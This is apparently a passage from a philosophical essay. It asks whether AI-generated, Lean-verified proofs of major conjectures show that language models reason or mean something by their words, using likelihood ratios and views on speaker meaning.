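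Other results are less clear-cut evidence. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models proved this conjecture about prime numbers in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. The title mocks "stochastic parrots", a phrase critics coined in 2021 for systems that put words together without reference to their meaning. But a comment under the post links to an announcement suggesting that a person may have found a proof several months earlier. People were also working on the Unique Games conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish a milestone of their own amid rumours of an AI proof, though nobody had published a proof of the conjecture for a model to copy.

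A model that only imitates would be unlikely to reply with the exponent 9/4 and its proof. With invented numbers again, suppose a model that can work out new mathematics has a 1 in 100 chance of producing this reply, and one that only rearranges what people have written has a 1 in 10 million chance. The likelihood ratio is then 100,000 in favour of the model that can work out new mathematics.

The ratio is much smaller if the question is whether the model means anything by its words. Suppose every model that means something can work out new mathematics, and half of the models that mean nothing can too. The chance of the proof is then 1 in 100 if the model means something and about 1 in 200 if it doesn't, a ratio of 2. The figure of one half is open to dispute, but it is not close to zero. A calculator is not a mimic either, as *AI and Consciousness* points out, and few people think it means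 anything when it displays "12".

### What the proofs leave open

The proofs show that the models did not copy the answers, but the models still relied on concepts and methods they learned from human mathematics. Human mathematicians also learn from other people, so this reliance is no reason to deny that the models can reason.

If engineers reward a model whenever a checker accepts its proof, the model produces particular steps because they work, whether or not a person would have written them. Schwitzgebel and Pober's mimicry argument is therefore weakest for such proofs. It is stronger for a chatbot's remark that it enjoyed solving the problem, because people write such remarks and no checker can test them.

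Gilestro's subject is intelligence, which he defines as the capacity to achieve goals in a wide range of situations. He regards two other questions as open: whether an LLM's symbols connect with the world, and whether it recognises rules of correct use as rules or merely conforms to them. He does not claim that proofs settle whether LLMs understand or mean anything.

Lean checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones, not what the words are about, so checking a proof in Lean can't settle the question about the world. This matters less in mathematics. To mean dog by "dog", a speaker may need to have dealt with dogs, but nobody deals with prime numbers in that way. Proving new theorems about primes may be much of what it takes to have the concept of a prime number. The proofs are therefore better evidence that a model means something by "prime" than that it means anything by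 "dog" or "rain". Davidson would still ask whether a speaker could have mathematical concepts while lacking most others.

Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that theorems and proofs are only the residue of mathematics and that its real product is human understanding. By that standard, the work on the October proofs was unfinished if, as Aaronson remarked, people had understood almost none of them. But the standard concerns people's understanding, and a model could understand something it had explained badly.

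The quality of the explanation matters for speaker meaning, since a speaker who intends to get something across will usually try to help the hearer follow. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper almost impossible to read without AI help. The paper cited earlier work without explaining why that work could be used, and many of the citations were irrelevant. When she asked an AI system for a clear statement of what one part of the proof achieved, it put one together from claims scattered through the paper. A tester could check for speaker meaning by paraphrasing a step wrongly and seeing whether the model corrects the misunderstanding and adjusts its later explanations to account for it.
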